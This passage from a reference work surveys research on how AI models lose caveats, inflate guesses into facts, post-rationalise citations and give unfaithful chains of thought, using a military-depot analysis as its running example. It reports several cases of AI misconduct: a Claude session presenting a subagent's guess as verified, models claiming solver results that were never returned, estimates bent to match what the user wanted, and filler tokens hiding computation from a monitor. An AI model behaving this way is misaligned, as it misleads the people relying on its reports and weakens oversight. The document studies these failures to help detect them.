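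Having a model judge its answer in a new context does not remove the problem either. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models judged their own and each other's wrong answers to questions about medical images, in a new context and with no indication of who had written them. All six were more likely to accept their own errors, with odds ratios from 2.3 to 8.5. If a model accepted half of the other models' wrong answers, an odds ratio of 2.3 would mean that it accepted about 70 per cent of comparable errors of its own, and 8.5 would mean about 89 per cent. The gap in knowledge that led a model to an error probably also kept it from recognising the error. The guess had not become familiar through repetition, since the judging model had not seen the earlier reasoning.

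Careful procedure cannot fill such a gap. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) tested a method in which a model drafts an answer, writes questions about its own claims, answers them separately and then revises. Without outside tools, the error rate fell from 21.7 to 18.8 per cent on molecular formulas and rose from 5.8 to 6.0 per cent on crystal structures. The model lacked the reference values it needed. In the depot example, another photograph might show what is in the trucks, but rereading the chain of thought will not.

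### What the uncertainty adds up to

Suppose the stockpiling argument needs three premises, with these invented probabilities:

- The depot supplies the units taking part: 0.8
- The trucks are bringing goods in: 0.7
- The exercise really does start in June: 0.9

If the premises are independent, the probability that all three hold is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.504.

The premises may well not be independent. A depot that supplies units about to go on exercise is more likely to be receiving goods. Without knowing how the premises are related, an analyst can still work out that the probability of all three holding is between 0.4 and 0.7. The maximum is 0.7 because all three cannot hold more often than the least likely one does. The minimum occurs when no two premises ever fail together. The probability that at least one fails is then 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.6, which leaves a probability of 0.4 that all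 three hold.

None of these figures is the probability that the army is stockpiling. The army might be stockpiling for some other reason, or by rail. And even if all three premises hold, the trucks might be bringing furniture. The full calculation is:

P(stockpiling) = P(stockpiling if all three hold) × P(all three hold) + P(stockpiling if any fails) × P(any fails)

If stockpiling is 90 per cent likely when all three premises hold and 30 per cent likely otherwise, its overall probability with independent premises is 0.9 × 0.504 + 0.3 × 0.496, or about 0.60. If the 90 and 30 per cent stay the same, the limits of 0.4 and 0.7 on the probability that all three premises hold give a range from 0.54 to 0.72. The figure of 0.504 measures only how likely it is that all the premises in the report's argument are right.

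The same formula shows the effect of treating guesses as facts. If the chain of thought treats the first two premises as given, only the date remains uncertain, and the joint probability rises to 0.9. The probability of stockpiling becomes 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.84. On ODNI's scale, the judgment moves from "likely" to "very likely" without any new evidence.

### Listing the premises before reasoning

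One remedy is to make the model write down the premises it needs before it starts reasoning. *Audit-of-Understanding* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin et al., 2025) does this with three prompts. In the first, the model lists the premises needed to answer the question, without answering it, and the method classes each as given, inferred or missing. In the second, the model checks whether the question states or clearly implies each premise. In the third, it answers using only the supported premises. If an essential premise is missing, the model has to give a conditional answer or explain why it can't give an exact one.

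For the depot, the list might be:

> P1. The counts were 4 and 14. *Given.*
> P2. The second count was ten higher. *Inferred.*
> P3. The depot supplies the units taking part. *Missing.*
> P4. The trucks are bringing goods in. *Missing.*

In this section, "inferred" covers only what follows from the material supplied, which is a narrower meaning than elsewhere in this reference. The model could then write that the second count was higher, and that this would point to stockpiling only if assumptions P3 and P4 were true. Labeling the assumptions before any later step can use them prevents them from being mistaken for facts.

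Abdaljalil and colleagues prove that if the audit is perfect, no unsupported premise can affect the answer. This follows almost directly from their definition of the method, which lets the answer depend only on premises that passed the audit. Their analysis of imperfect audits is more useful. They trace the added risk to unsupported premises that the audit lets through and sound ones that it rejects. If its errors were independent, an audit that catches 80 per cent of unsupported premises would catch both P3 and P4 only 64 per cent of the time.

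The researchers tested the method on three sets of mathematical word problems with small, older models. Mistral-7B got 48, 64 and 74 per cent right, 4 to 8 points more than with an ordinary chain of thought. The largest reported gain, 45 points, is over a different method that samples 20 chains and takes the most common answer, and that method often did worse than a single chain. Phi-3.5 Mini, the strongest of the three models, improved only marginally.

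These results provide little evidence about analytic reports. School mathematics problems normally supply everything needed, so the "missing" label rarely applies. The experiments measured correct answers and did not count how many unsupported premises went undetected. The same model also writes the list and audits it, without outside evidence. If the model never considers the direction of the trucks, it will leave P4 off the list and P4 will not be audited. The finance results suggest this is a real risk, since most models there could not name a premise that researchers had deliberately removed.

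### Recovering the premises of a finished argument

Another approach is to start from the conclusion and work out which premises it needs. Logicians call an argument with an unstated part an *enthymeme*, such as "The forecast is for rain, so take an umbrella." The premise *r* (rain is forecast) does not by itself imply *u* (take an umbrella). Adding the premise *r → u* ("if rain is forecast, take an umbrella") makes the argument valid.

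Feng and Hunter (2026), in *Making Implicit Premises Explicit in Logical Understanding of Enthymemes*, automated the task of filling in an argument's unstated premises and testing whether its claim follows. A language model, DeepSeek v3.2, received a premise and a claim and wrote one to three short statements linking them. Other software translated all the sentences into logical formulas and treated closely similar phrases as the same. A solver then tested whether the stated and added premises could all be true while the claim was false. If they could not, the claim followed from them.

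The researchers tried this on two collections of arguments and short stories, each with an unstated premise. In one story, Jane teaches piano, and the claim is that she spent the morning drinking coffee and reading. The unstated premise is that none of her students had a lesson that day. For 250 valid examples from each collection, the table gives the share in which the solver found that the claim followed.

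| Premises added | Stories (ANLI) | Arguments (ARCT) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.6% | 27.6% |
| The collection's own premise | 52.0% | 29.2% |
| One generated statement | 62.4% | 48.0% |
| Three generated statements | 71.6% | 56.0% |

Generated statements helped, and three helped more than one. But the first row calls for caution, because the system still accepted almost half of the story claims with no linking premise at all. Treating similar phrases as equal lets the software handle ordinary language, but it can also hide the gap in reasoning that the test should expose. The premise supplied with each collection hardly improved the result, so success probably depends a good deal on wording.

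Feng and Hunter used fixed pairs of helpful and unhelpful premises in their evaluation and did not test free generation. A premise that completes an argument may also be false, or may not be the one the writer had in mind. For the depot, "the trucks are bringing goods in" and "the army stockpiles before every exercise" would each help to complete the argument, but an analyst would want to investigate them differently.

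A strict logical check can also reject conclusions that do follow. In the contract study, Wang and colleagues had models translate the clauses into formulas, then ran a solver on the formulas. With Claude's translations, the solver mislabelled "not settled" as "follows" in only 3.9 per cent of examples, down from 20.3 per cent with the simple prompt. But overall accuracy was 74.5 per cent, compared with 83.0 per cent when Claude judged the formulas itself. With DeepSeek's translations, the solver also mislabelled "follows" as "not settled" in 21.5 per cent of examples, often because the translation lacked a premise. Some translations instead added obligations that were not in the contract.

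A solver's result is evidence only if the solver has run. When the researchers told the five models to classify the formulas by running the solver, all of them sometimes reported a definite answer even though the real solver returned "not settled". The rate ranged from 15.3 per cent for GPT-OSS-120B to 52.5 per cent for Qwen2.5-72B. Excluding cases of invalid code, Qwen's rate was 28.6 per cent. Like a false claim to have checked the photograph dates, such an answer presents a guess as a test result.

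Wang and colleagues propose using the solver to find the smallest set of extra premises that would settle a question, then asking a lawyer about only those. They have not yet tested this. The method would also suit an analyst, who has no time to confirm obvious premises, such as that June follows May, but does need to decide whether the trucks were delivering.

When someone rejects a premise, the steps that relied on it need to change too. Wu's programming tool links each assumption to the lines of code it affects and rewrites only those lines when a developer changes the assumption. The tool altered less code than other methods but handled knock-on changes poorly. Finding the assumptions was also difficult. The best open model scored 0.66 on a strict measure that required naming the same design decision as the reference list. A score of 1 would mean finding every assumption and adding no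 false ones.

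## How caveats are lost when work is passed on

Models often share a task. A helper model may read the sources and write a summary, and a second model then writes the report from the summary alone. A single model can do much the same to itself by saving a note and reading it in a later session. In both cases the reader gets only what the writer of the summary or note kept. Three kinds of change are common:

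| Change | Helper's note on the depot | After it is passed on |
|---|---|---|
| The source is removed | "An official quoted in the press says an exercise starts in June." | "An exercise starts in June." |
| A guess is promoted to a fact | "The trucks may be bringing goods in." | "The trucks are bringing goods in." |
| A claim is widened | "This depot held more trucks on 3 May than on 10 April." | "Truck numbers are rising at the army's depots." |

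Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, call these attribution removal, status promotion and scope broadening. They can occur separately. For example, "Satellite counts suggest that the army's depots are filling up" includes its source and a hedge, but it is too broad because the counts cover one depot.

### A guess reported as verified

The Opus 4.8 session described earlier, in which Claude wrongly claimed to have verified which model produced some transcripts, contains two of these changes. The first came when Claude built a table of the transcripts and entered Haiku 4.5 in the model column because of one line in a colleague's README (the file that explains a dataset). The table did not mention the README, so its readers would have taken the name for part of the data.

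The researcher then suggested sending a subagent (a second copy of Claude that does one task and reports back) to investigate a particular run. The subagent could not tell from the run which model had produced the transcripts. It reported this and guessed that the model was Opus 4.7.

In the transcript Anthropic published, Claude called this report "a significant correction" in its reasoning at turn 57. Claude then checked only side points, such as what a codename stood for. At turn 58, it presented the guess to the researcher as verified, without the caveat.

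The status therefore changed between turns 57 and 58. Before, the answer was a guess with a caveat, and afterwards it was a verified fact, though no evidence on the disputed point had arrived in between. The word "correction" had already removed the doubt before Claude checked anything. An accurate message would have been:

> The subagent could not establish which model produced the transcripts. It guessed Opus 4.7. I checked the codename, but that does not settle the question.

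The researcher would then have known to ask the colleague who made the dataset.

### What summaries keep

In *Facts Without Rules*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of loss in 36 invented scenarios in which one model hands work to another. Each transcript contained facts the second model needed, along with markers such as "not confirmed" or "do not include in the final report". A judge model scored how well each survived, from 0 (absent) to 1 (fully preserved). In summaries of any length, the markers averaged about 0.80. With a limit of 25 words, their average fell to about 0.57, while nearly all the facts survived. How well a summary kept its facts was almost uncorrelated with how well it kept its markers, so a summary with every figure right may still have lost the caveats. However, hedges were only one of four types of marker, and many of the markers concerned privacy,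 so the 0.57 score doesn't show how well hedges alone survived.

Some handoffs have no place to record doubt. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*, point out that a model often passes on a search query, a tool call or a completed form that contains only the option it chose. If a helper model fills in "Direction of goods: in", the form looks the same whether the helper was 51 or 99 per cent sure. The next model may trust the entry more because it is neatly filled in. In their tests, signalling the first model's uncertainty to the second made every model less overconfident. They argue that a single confidence score is not enough, because it does not explain what the doubt is about or how to resolve it.

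Summaries also broaden claims. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. Three of the models generalised too broadly in 26 to 73 per cent of cases, even when the prompt asked for accuracy. In a direct comparison with human summaries, the odds of a broad generalisation were 4.85 times as high for the models (95 per cent confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). All ten models date from 2025 or earlier, but Singha Roy and colleagues found smoothed conclusions in reports by 2026 models, which suggests that the problem persists.

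Losses accumulate when a system summarises repeatedly. According to *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026), a common design for long tasks keeps a running summary and writes each version from the last. Once a version omits a caveat, the next cannot restore it without going back to the original. If each rewrite has a 90 per cent chance of keeping a caveat, the chance that it survives ten rewrites is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent.

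### Tracing errors to the model that made them

*Who is the Agent to Blame?* traces faulty sentences in finished deep research reports back through the models that handled them. It covers 20 research questions and three open-source systems. In Nvidia's AI-Q, a planner drafts an outline, a search service returns extracts and a short answer, researcher models write notes from these, and an orchestrator writes the report. MS-Agent adds a reporter, which drafts the chapters.

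The method checks each sentence only against the input its writer received. A judge model first looks for supporting passages in that input, and counts the sentence as a hallucination if they do not fully support it. The judge then sets aside passages that have no citation and checks whether the rest still support the sentence. Finally, it checks whether the sentence carries over the citations it needs. If the sentence passes, the program moves to the model that wrote the supporting passage and repeats the test. It stops when it finds a fault or reaches an original document.

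To validate the automatic test, two graduate students independently labelled each of 50 sentences from AI-Q (kappa 0.71), and a third settled disagreements. The test matched the students' labels in 76 per cent of cases (kappa 0.62), so about a quarter of its labels may be wrong. A trace through several models can combine several such errors.

| System | Role | Sampled sentences with a mistake | Share of final-report errors that began there |
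|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Q | Planner | 22.0% | None |
| | Search service's answers | 62.0% | 0.4% |
| | Researcher | 70.8% | 14.8% |
| | Orchestrator | 30.9% | 84.7% |
| MS-Agent | Researcher | 46.6% | None |
| | Reporter | 61.6% | 47.4% |
| | Orchestrator | 16.8% | 52.6% |
| TrajectoryKit | Researcher | 50.0% | None |
| | Orchestrator | 92.5% | 100% |

In all three systems, most errors in the final report were traced to the orchestrator, even though in AI-Q and MS-Agent it made fewer mistakes than the researchers. One reason is that some of the researchers' mistakes never reach the report. Another is that the tracing method checks the orchestrator first and stops at the first fault. If a researcher states a guess as fact and the orchestrator then drops the citation, the method attributes the error only to the orchestrator. The shares of errors attributed to earlier stages are therefore probably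 too low.

About 70 per cent of the errors by AI-Q's orchestrator were citation faults and the rest were hallucinations. In TrajectoryKit, which runs on one small model throughout, 95 per cent of the errors were hallucinations. Its orchestrator often attributed an invented statistic to a real source.

One AI-Q error began with the search service, which stated that a new US Space Force office would feed its tracking data into joint databases. None of the retrieved pages contained this claim. The researcher model repeated it and attached the pages' URLs. The orchestrator model then wrote that there were plans to integrate the data, and cited the same real articles. Both models had reported their input faithfully, and a reader would see a modest claim with several citations.

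In another case, a researcher invented a procedure for scheduling cloud computing capacity, complete with commands. The orchestrator reduced it to a general recommendation, leaving out the commands that a specialist might have recognised as false.

Two simple changes to AI-Q seemed to help in a test on 50 questions. One replaced the researchers' notes with the original extracts, and the other told the orchestrator not to use uncited information. Each raised the share of claims supported by their citations from 64.5 to about 70 per cent. But the standard errors were three to four points, so the true gain could be much smaller.

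These figures measure missing citations and invented claims better than they measure lost caveats. The judge's instructions let it rate a sentence as fully supported if the source backs "most" of its information, so a sentence that has lost only the word "possibly" might well pass.

### When a remark becomes a fact in memory

A faulty note can do more harm than a faulty summary in one report, because it can affect every later task that uses it. In their survey of 683 papers, Chen and colleagues examine agents that keep rewriting their own notes, skills and procedures. They define provenance loss as the removal of information about where a stored item came from, who contributed it or how the agent derived it. They use the term "laundering" for cases where the item then appears to have a stronger standing than its origin justifies.

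A note can be true and still not show where it came from. "The depot supplies the units taking part" might come from an official list, a user's hunch or the model's own guess. A later model cannot tell which from the wording, so the writer has to record the origin when saving the note. *Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation* (2026) relates this to source monitoring, the psychological theory of how people distinguish what they observed from what they produced in their own minds. A memory that stores evidence and derived facts as the same kind of record loses that distinction.

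For ordinary conversation, the survey draws on *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026). Mao, Zhao and colleagues ran 1,600 tasks on 16 models in two agent programs. In each task, a user made a claim in one chat. The researchers then deleted the conversation but left any notes the agent had saved, and asked three neutral questions in a new chat.

In one task, the user insisted that throwing away belongings is never right and praised a keep-everything method called "Sentimental Archiving". The agent noted this as the user's preference. When later asked for a guide for clients with cluttered rooms, the agent turned that preference into professional advice, telling the clients to catalogue every item by this method.

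Mao and colleagues report that agents gave the claim a stronger status than the user had in 38.8 per cent of runs and dropped the attribution in 25.0 per cent. It is not entirely clear what these figures count. Among runs in which the agent had agreed to remember or apply the claim, it strengthened the claim's status in 75.2 per cent but saved the claim in only 68.6 per cent, so the 38.8 per cent figure must include more than saved notes.

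Later answers relied on the claim in 68.1 per cent of runs with a saved note and 35.6 per cent of runs without one, where the model could still reach the same view on its own. Between runs of the same task, the gap was still 28.4 points. The note may not explain the whole difference, because an agent that saves a claim may also be more inclined to agree with it. Newer models, including GPT-6 Sol, relied on the claims less often, but their rate was still higher with a saved note (40.8 per cent) than without one (16.8 per cent).

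Retracting the claim in conversation had little effect. With MiniMax-M3 in one of the programs, a retraction reduced reliance on the claim from 36.3 to 33.6 per cent, while asking the agent to correct or delete the note reduced it to 30.3 per cent.

*When Memory Becomes Authority* (Zhan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect of a claim's source by putting the same claim into pairs of conversation histories. In one history the user stated the claim, and in the other it came from a source the user had not endorsed, such as a third-party report. Seven models wrote notes on both histories, using seven sets of instructions.

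The notes omitted 74.0 per cent of the unendorsed claims, kept 8.2 per cent with their status intact and gave 17.8 per cent a stronger status than they deserved. About two-thirds of the claims that remained in the notes therefore had an inflated status. Inflation occurred in 48 of the 49 combinations of model and instructions, and in the other the model omitted every unendorsed claim.

Requiring the models to keep the claim raised the share of claims given a stronger status to 55.8 per cent. Telling them also to preserve the speaker, the uncertainty and any endorsement cut that share to 9.9 per cent, so most of this loss is avoidable.

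In a further test, models had to decide whether to act on notes that contained only the claim. They took the action in 50.3 per cent of cases where the source did not permit it and in 49.4 per cent of cases where it did, so they could not tell the two apart without the source. Labelling each note's status separately worked much better than mentioning the source in the note's text.

This benchmark uses "authority" to mean permission to act, which is different from strength of evidence. Its rules rank a user's statement above a tool's output because only the user can say what the user wants. For a factual question, such as how many trucks were at the depot, an analyst would usually rank the tool's output above the user's statement.

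### What merging drops

Ordinary software can also lose the origin of a note. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory system that IBM uses in its products. After each task, the agent writes one to three short lessons. The system merges near-duplicates into guidelines and records how many lessons support each guideline. In one test, it turned 290 lessons into 191 guidelines, 144 of which were each based on only one lesson.

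An earlier version built the record for each merged guideline from a fixed list of fields and silently dropped everything else, including the support count and a tag that another team relied on. The guidelines still read correctly, so nothing looked wrong, but the system could no longer use the support count to select guidelines for the agent. A separate fault counted some lessons twice. The developers now check that the support counts add up to the original number of lessons, which would catch both faults.

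Jayaram and colleagues conclude that support measures how often a lesson recurs and not whether it is correct, so even an accurate count can mislead. One guideline with high support was to keep requesting pages of results until a page held fewer items than the limit. The agent assumed a limit of 20, but the default was 5, so it stopped after the first page. In the depot example, five notes repeating the official's statement about June would give that statement a support count of five, though all five depend on one official.

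Deleting a bad note may not remove its effects, because other notes may already depend on it. Chen and colleagues cite an attack that planted false records, which an agent then used to build a reusable skill. In 80 per cent of cases, the attack still worked after the original records were deleted. An analyst who corrects the note about which units the depot supplies would also have to find every summary written from it. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found no benchmark in its catalogue that tests such a chain from beginning to end.

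## Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

Even a report that keeps every source and caveat can give the wrong reasons for its conclusion. Suppose the user adds to the depot request, "The director is sure the army is stockpiling." The model decides on stockpiling because of that remark, then searches the source record for something to cite and finds the truck counts. It writes, "The army is probably stockpiling, because the number of trucks rose from 4 to 14." The counts are real and the citation is correct, but the model might have reached the same conclusion if the number had fallen.

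*Reasoning faithfulness* is whether a model's stated reasons are the ones that produced its answer. A checker can test source support by comparing a sentence with a document, but reasoning faithfulness concerns causes, so testing it usually means changing something and running the model again.

The difference between stated and real reasons hardly matters for an observation, since anyone can check it against the source record. It matters more for a conclusion, because readers use the stated reasons to decide when to change their minds. If the director turns out to have been guessing, readers of this report won't know to doubt its conclusion.

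### Citations added after the answer

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program finds documents and a model answers from them, usually with citations. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls a citation faithful if the model retrieved the document, the document supports the statement, and the document causally influenced the statement. Most checks test only whether the document supports the statement. A model that already knows that Berlin is the capital of Germany can answer from memory and then cite a page that agrees. Wallat and colleagues call this *post-rationalisation*, and the text it produces is the same as if the model had used the page.

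To look for it, they took short phrases from answers by Command R+, a model built to give cited answers, pasted each phrase into another document and asked the question again. A bare phrase such as "Emperor penguin" gives the model no information, so adding it should not lead the model to cite the document. The model cited the altered document in 12 per cent of cases when the document was random, 57 per cent when it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55 per cent when the answer had already cited it for something else.

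Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, and added a control. In one case the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited the article on Ledger. The researchers then pasted four words of that answer into the plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the Ledger article was still available.

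This happened for 9 to 15 per cent of cited sentences on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 3 per cent on a set based on other web pages. The control also showed that high citation rates can mislead. When the altered passage was one that the answer already cited elsewhere, 79 to 90 per cent of the new answers cited it somewhere, but all of them did so without the pasted words. Wallat and colleagues had no such control, so their 55 per cent figure needs particular caution.

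A citation that moves this easily depends on matching words, but the model may still have taken its answer from the original article. Khan and Bhuyan also acknowledge that citing the plot summary could count as following the instructions once the summary contains the words of the answer.

Rewarding correct final answers did not help. Three search agents trained this way from the same model moved their citations about as often as the original model, or slightly more. The experiment would probably have detected a difference of seven percentage points.

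Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested more directly where answers came from. They chose a number, typically a date, that appeared in both the answer and the retrieved passages, replaced it throughout the passages with a false one, and asked again. If the model gave the false number, it had used the passages, and if it repeated the original, they counted the answer as coming from memory. In the depot example, an evaluator could change the tool's count from 14 to 9. If the report still gave 14, the model must have got the number elsewhere, perhaps from the user's message.

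Across six open models, between 1.2 and 15.7 per cent of the answers that the test could classify came from memory. Within one family, the share rose from 1.2 per cent for the smallest model to 13.3 per cent for the largest. The share also depended on how far the date was changed. For a model with 7 billion parameters, it was 4.6 per cent when the date was changed by two to five years and 16.3 per cent when it was changed by more than a century. Some of these answers may therefore come from a model that read the date and rejected it as absurd.

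The four largest models included citations in 89 to 100 per cent of the answers they gave from memory, about as often as in answers from the passages. An automatic support checker could not distinguish the two groups. A better checker could have done so in this experiment, because the altered passages no longer contained the remembered date and a simple search for the number would have exposed most of the false citations. In ordinary use, however, the passage would contain the correct date, so comparing the sentence with its source would not show whether the model got the date from the passage or from memory.

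Finding out what a model knows does not show what it used to answer. In 220 cases, the 7-billion-parameter model could supply the original value without any passages, but in 191 of them it still followed the altered passage. Abbas and colleagues conclude that their best detector measures what a model knew more than what it used, and is too inaccurate to act on.

In about a quarter of the cases, the largest model in that family (14 billion parameters) reported the passage's value, gave the value it had memorized and flagged the source as apparently wrong. Such an answer is more useful to an analyst because it separates the evidence from the model's own belief.

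### Hints that change the answer

The standard test of a chain of thought also changes the input. Researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint towards an option it didn't choose, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C." If the model switches to C and its chain of thought doesn't mention the professor, they call the chain unfaithful.

Miles Turpin and colleagues used this kind of test in 2023 and argued that models' explanations were systematically unfaithful. Yanda Chen and colleagues used it in 2025 and considered chains of thought useful for monitoring models, but not sufficient on their own.

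In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) repeated the test on three small models with three kinds of hint. At least 80 per cent of the chains that led to a switched answer did not mention the hint. When the hint was hidden in metadata or marked with black squares, almost none of these chains mentioned it. Reasoning models, which developers train to think at length before answering, appear to mention hints more often, but still far from always.

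These percentages cover only cases in which the hint changed the answer, so they do not measure how often a remark like the one about the director would sway a model.

### An incomplete chain can still be a real one

Zaman and Srivastava dispute the usual interpretation of their own result. A model's computation runs through many parts of the network at once, so any short account of it in words must leave things out. A chain of thought that omits the hint may therefore be incomplete without being false. They offer three kinds of evidence for this.

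Chains of reasoning that failed the hint test often passed other tests. When the researchers replaced the whole chain with three dots, the answer changed in more than 20 per cent of cases in many settings, and the highest rate was 60 per cent. In those cases the written reasoning had contributed to the answer. In another test, the researchers made models "unlearn" single steps of their reasoning. For one model, at least half of the chains they could test this way contained a step whose unlearning changed the answer.

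They also sampled many chains for each question and estimated the chance that at least one of *k* chains would mention the hint. If *c* of the *n* sampled chains mention it, the chance is:

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* chains from *n*. With the professor's hint and 16 chains, one model reached almost 0.9, while the other two stayed below 0.5. For the other hints, extra chains made little difference.

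This is weaker support than it may seem. If each chain had only a 13 per cent chance of mentioning the professor, at least one of 16 would do so with probability 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or about 0.89, but someone who commissions a report reads one chain at most. The result still suggests a use for repeated sampling, since an influence missing from one chain may appear in another.

The third argument is that a hint can influence the answer through written reasoning that never mentions the hint. The remark about the director might lead the model to write "the trucks are bringing goods in", and that sentence might then lead it to conclude "stockpiling". Deleting the sentence would change the answer, so the sentence is a real reason for it. Zaman and Srivastava found that hints sometimes acted partly in this way.

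Zaman and Srivastava claim only that failing to mention an influence doesn't prove a chain of thought unfaithful, not that all chains are faithful. Their objection succeeds against the claim that chains of thought are mere decoration. It is less useful to the reader of an intelligence report, who needs to know about the director's opinion because it isn't evidence about the depot.

### Reasoning that leaves no text

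Some of a model's computation never appears in its chain of thought. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) told 13 models to answer immediately, without working anything out in writing. They inserted filler, such as a list of animal names, before the answer. The filler was the same for every question, so it could not carry information about any of them. Many models still became more accurate, by up to 13 percentage points, on tasks such as multiplying four-digit numbers or counting the variables in a piece of code.

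With filler, Claude Opus 4.5 could also meet a hidden arithmetic condition while doing its main task as accurately as before. A person reading the output would have seen an answer and a list of irrelevant words.

It is unclear how the filler helps. In one multiplication test, it still helped when the researchers prevented the model from using the question while processing the filler, so the model cannot have been working on the problem at those positions. The tasks were artificial, and the researchers do not claim that filler would hide misconduct from a monitor in realistic use. The experiments show that some useful computation leaves no readable trace, but it is still unknown how much of an analytic judgment forms that way.

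Wang (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, argues that researchers should by default look for a model's reasoning in its internal states and treat the written chain of thought as a partial view of it. Writing extra steps gives a model more computation as well as more text, so an improvement in accuracy does not show that the content of the steps caused it. The evidence includes experiments in which researchers could tell from a model's internal states whether an answer was correct before the model had written the relevant reasoning. However, many of the studies did not hold computation constant, and Wang presents the view as a working hypothesis.

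Wang also says that written steps are better evidence of how a model reached its answer when the model has to use them to get there. If the model uses a calculator to get the increase in the depot report, the logged subtraction of 4 from 14 is part of how it got the figure. A paragraph about why the trucks probably came isn't guaranteed to be part of how the model reached its conclusion.

### The same data with a different request

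The wording of a request can act as a hint too. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (Allen and Peterson, 2026) tested whether 14 models would reach the same conclusion from the same data when the user wanted a particular result. The models came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, and all could run code.

The researchers invented five years of prices at 50 hospitals, 18 of which went through a merger. They built in price rises of about 7 to 10 per cent in three departments and none in the other three, for an average of 4.17 per cent by the end of the period. Every model received a neutral request to determine whether hospitals raise prices after a merger, a request to show that they do, and a request to show that they do not. Repeated runs and a second version of the data that described shops brought the total to 2,160 responses.

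Among the most accurate models, a request to show an increase generally raised the estimate, and a request to show no increase pulled it towards zero. The second effect was especially strong in Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4. Allen and Peterson measure it as the share of the neutral estimate that disappears:

shift = (neutral estimate − estimate under pressure) ÷ neutral estimate

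If a model found a 2 per cent increase after the neutral request and 0.5 per cent when asked to show no increase, the shift would be 1.5/2, or 75 per cent. The paper plots each model's shift without listing the values. The models that were most accurate after the neutral request tended to shift the most.

The requests also affected the choice of method. Few analyses accounted for prices rising gradually after the merger. Those that did came mostly from the newest models when the user wanted to see an increase, and this method can make the estimate larger. A report could describe the method accurately and still leave out why the model chose it.

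Allen and Peterson argue that a model asked to "show that prices rose" could present its findings sympathetically without changing the estimate, even if the request is read as an instruction to argue a case, which a helpful assistant should follow. That seems right for any report that presents its numbers as measurements. But the researchers did not check whether the reports disclosed the effect of the request, so their experiment covers only the first half of a hint test. All the models they tested date from February 2026 or earlier.

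An analyst can run the same test on the depot without access to the model's internals. The analyst would give the model the same source record with three separate requests: to determine whether the army is stockpiling, to show that it is, and to show that it is not. If the model's conclusion changes to match the request each time, the truck counts are not determining it.

### Evidence strength inside the model

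If a model's words are an unreliable guide, a checker might read its internal states instead. Tayebi Arasteh (2026) tried this in *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, using 22 open models and 20,611 medical claims, each with one of four grades for the strength of its evidence, from high to very low. For each model, a simple statistical classifier learned to predict the grade from the model's internal state at the last word of the claim. Tayebi Arasteh also asked the models to state the grade themselves.

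| | Result (median across models) |
|---|---|
| Classifier reading internal states | 47% correct |
| Grade stated by the model, no examples | 22% correct |
| Grade stated by the model, eight examples | 22% correct |
| Guessing at random among four grades | 25% correct |

A checker with access to a model's internal states could use a classifier to flag weakly supported claims for review, even if the model stated every claim with equal confidence. When given a weak claim and a stronger one, a classifier trained for this purpose ranked them correctly about 69 per cent of the time.

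The comparison is less striking than it looks because almost half the test claims had the grade "low", so a program that always answered "low" would have scored 48.5 per cent. The ranking result is better evidence that the internal states contain a signal.

Most of that signal seems to come from vocabulary. A classifier that used only the words and letter sequences in each claim predicted the grades better than one that used the internal states, and adding the internal states to it did not help. When Tayebi Arasteh trained the internal-state classifier on two grading systems and tested it on a third, it did no better than chance. A checker could therefore get the same warning more easily from the text, and should not trust either classifier on claims from a new source.

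It is also doubtful that the models encoded the grades but failed to state them. About 96 per cent of the graded claims came from a database of clinical trials. Tayebi Arasteh ranked those trials by an automatic quality score and called the top band "moderate", the middle band "low" and the bottom band "very low". The classifier learned this scale from thousands of examples, while the models were given eight or none. They also received only the claim, without the trial behind it. A checker of a depot report would learn more by counting the photographs the conclusion is based on.

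### What a supervisor can tell from text alone

In *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, Mason and Anand (2026) argue that better judges cannot solve the problem as long as they see only text. They give the example of asking a model what a 2021 study by a Dr Yamamoto concluded. An honest model should report the conclusion if the study exists and decline to answer if it doesn't.

Their first result concerns a model that sees only the question, so its probabilities for each reply are the same in both worlds. Let ε be the error rate the supervisor tolerates. Honesty requires the model to give the correct answer with probability at least 1 − ε in the first world and to decline with probability at least 1 − ε in the second. These probabilities sum to at least 2(1 − ε), which exceeds 1 whenever ε is below 0.5, so the model cannot meet both requirements. With a tolerance of 10 per cent,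 for example, they would have to sum to at least 1.8.

A model that can search might find out which world it is in, so the second result concerns training. Suppose the supervisor can do only a limited amount of checking, and verifying the claim about Yamamoto would take more than that. The supervisor sees the same plausible sentence in both worlds and has to give it the same reward, so the model cannot learn from that reward to answer in one world and decline in the other. Adding more judges does not help if each sees only the text that the previous one passed on.

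The argument rests on these assumptions:

- The supervisor sees the finished text and nothing else about how the model produced it.
- The honest report and the fabrication read the same.
- Checking the claim costs more than the supervisor can spend, in both worlds.
- The reward depends only on what the supervisor observes.

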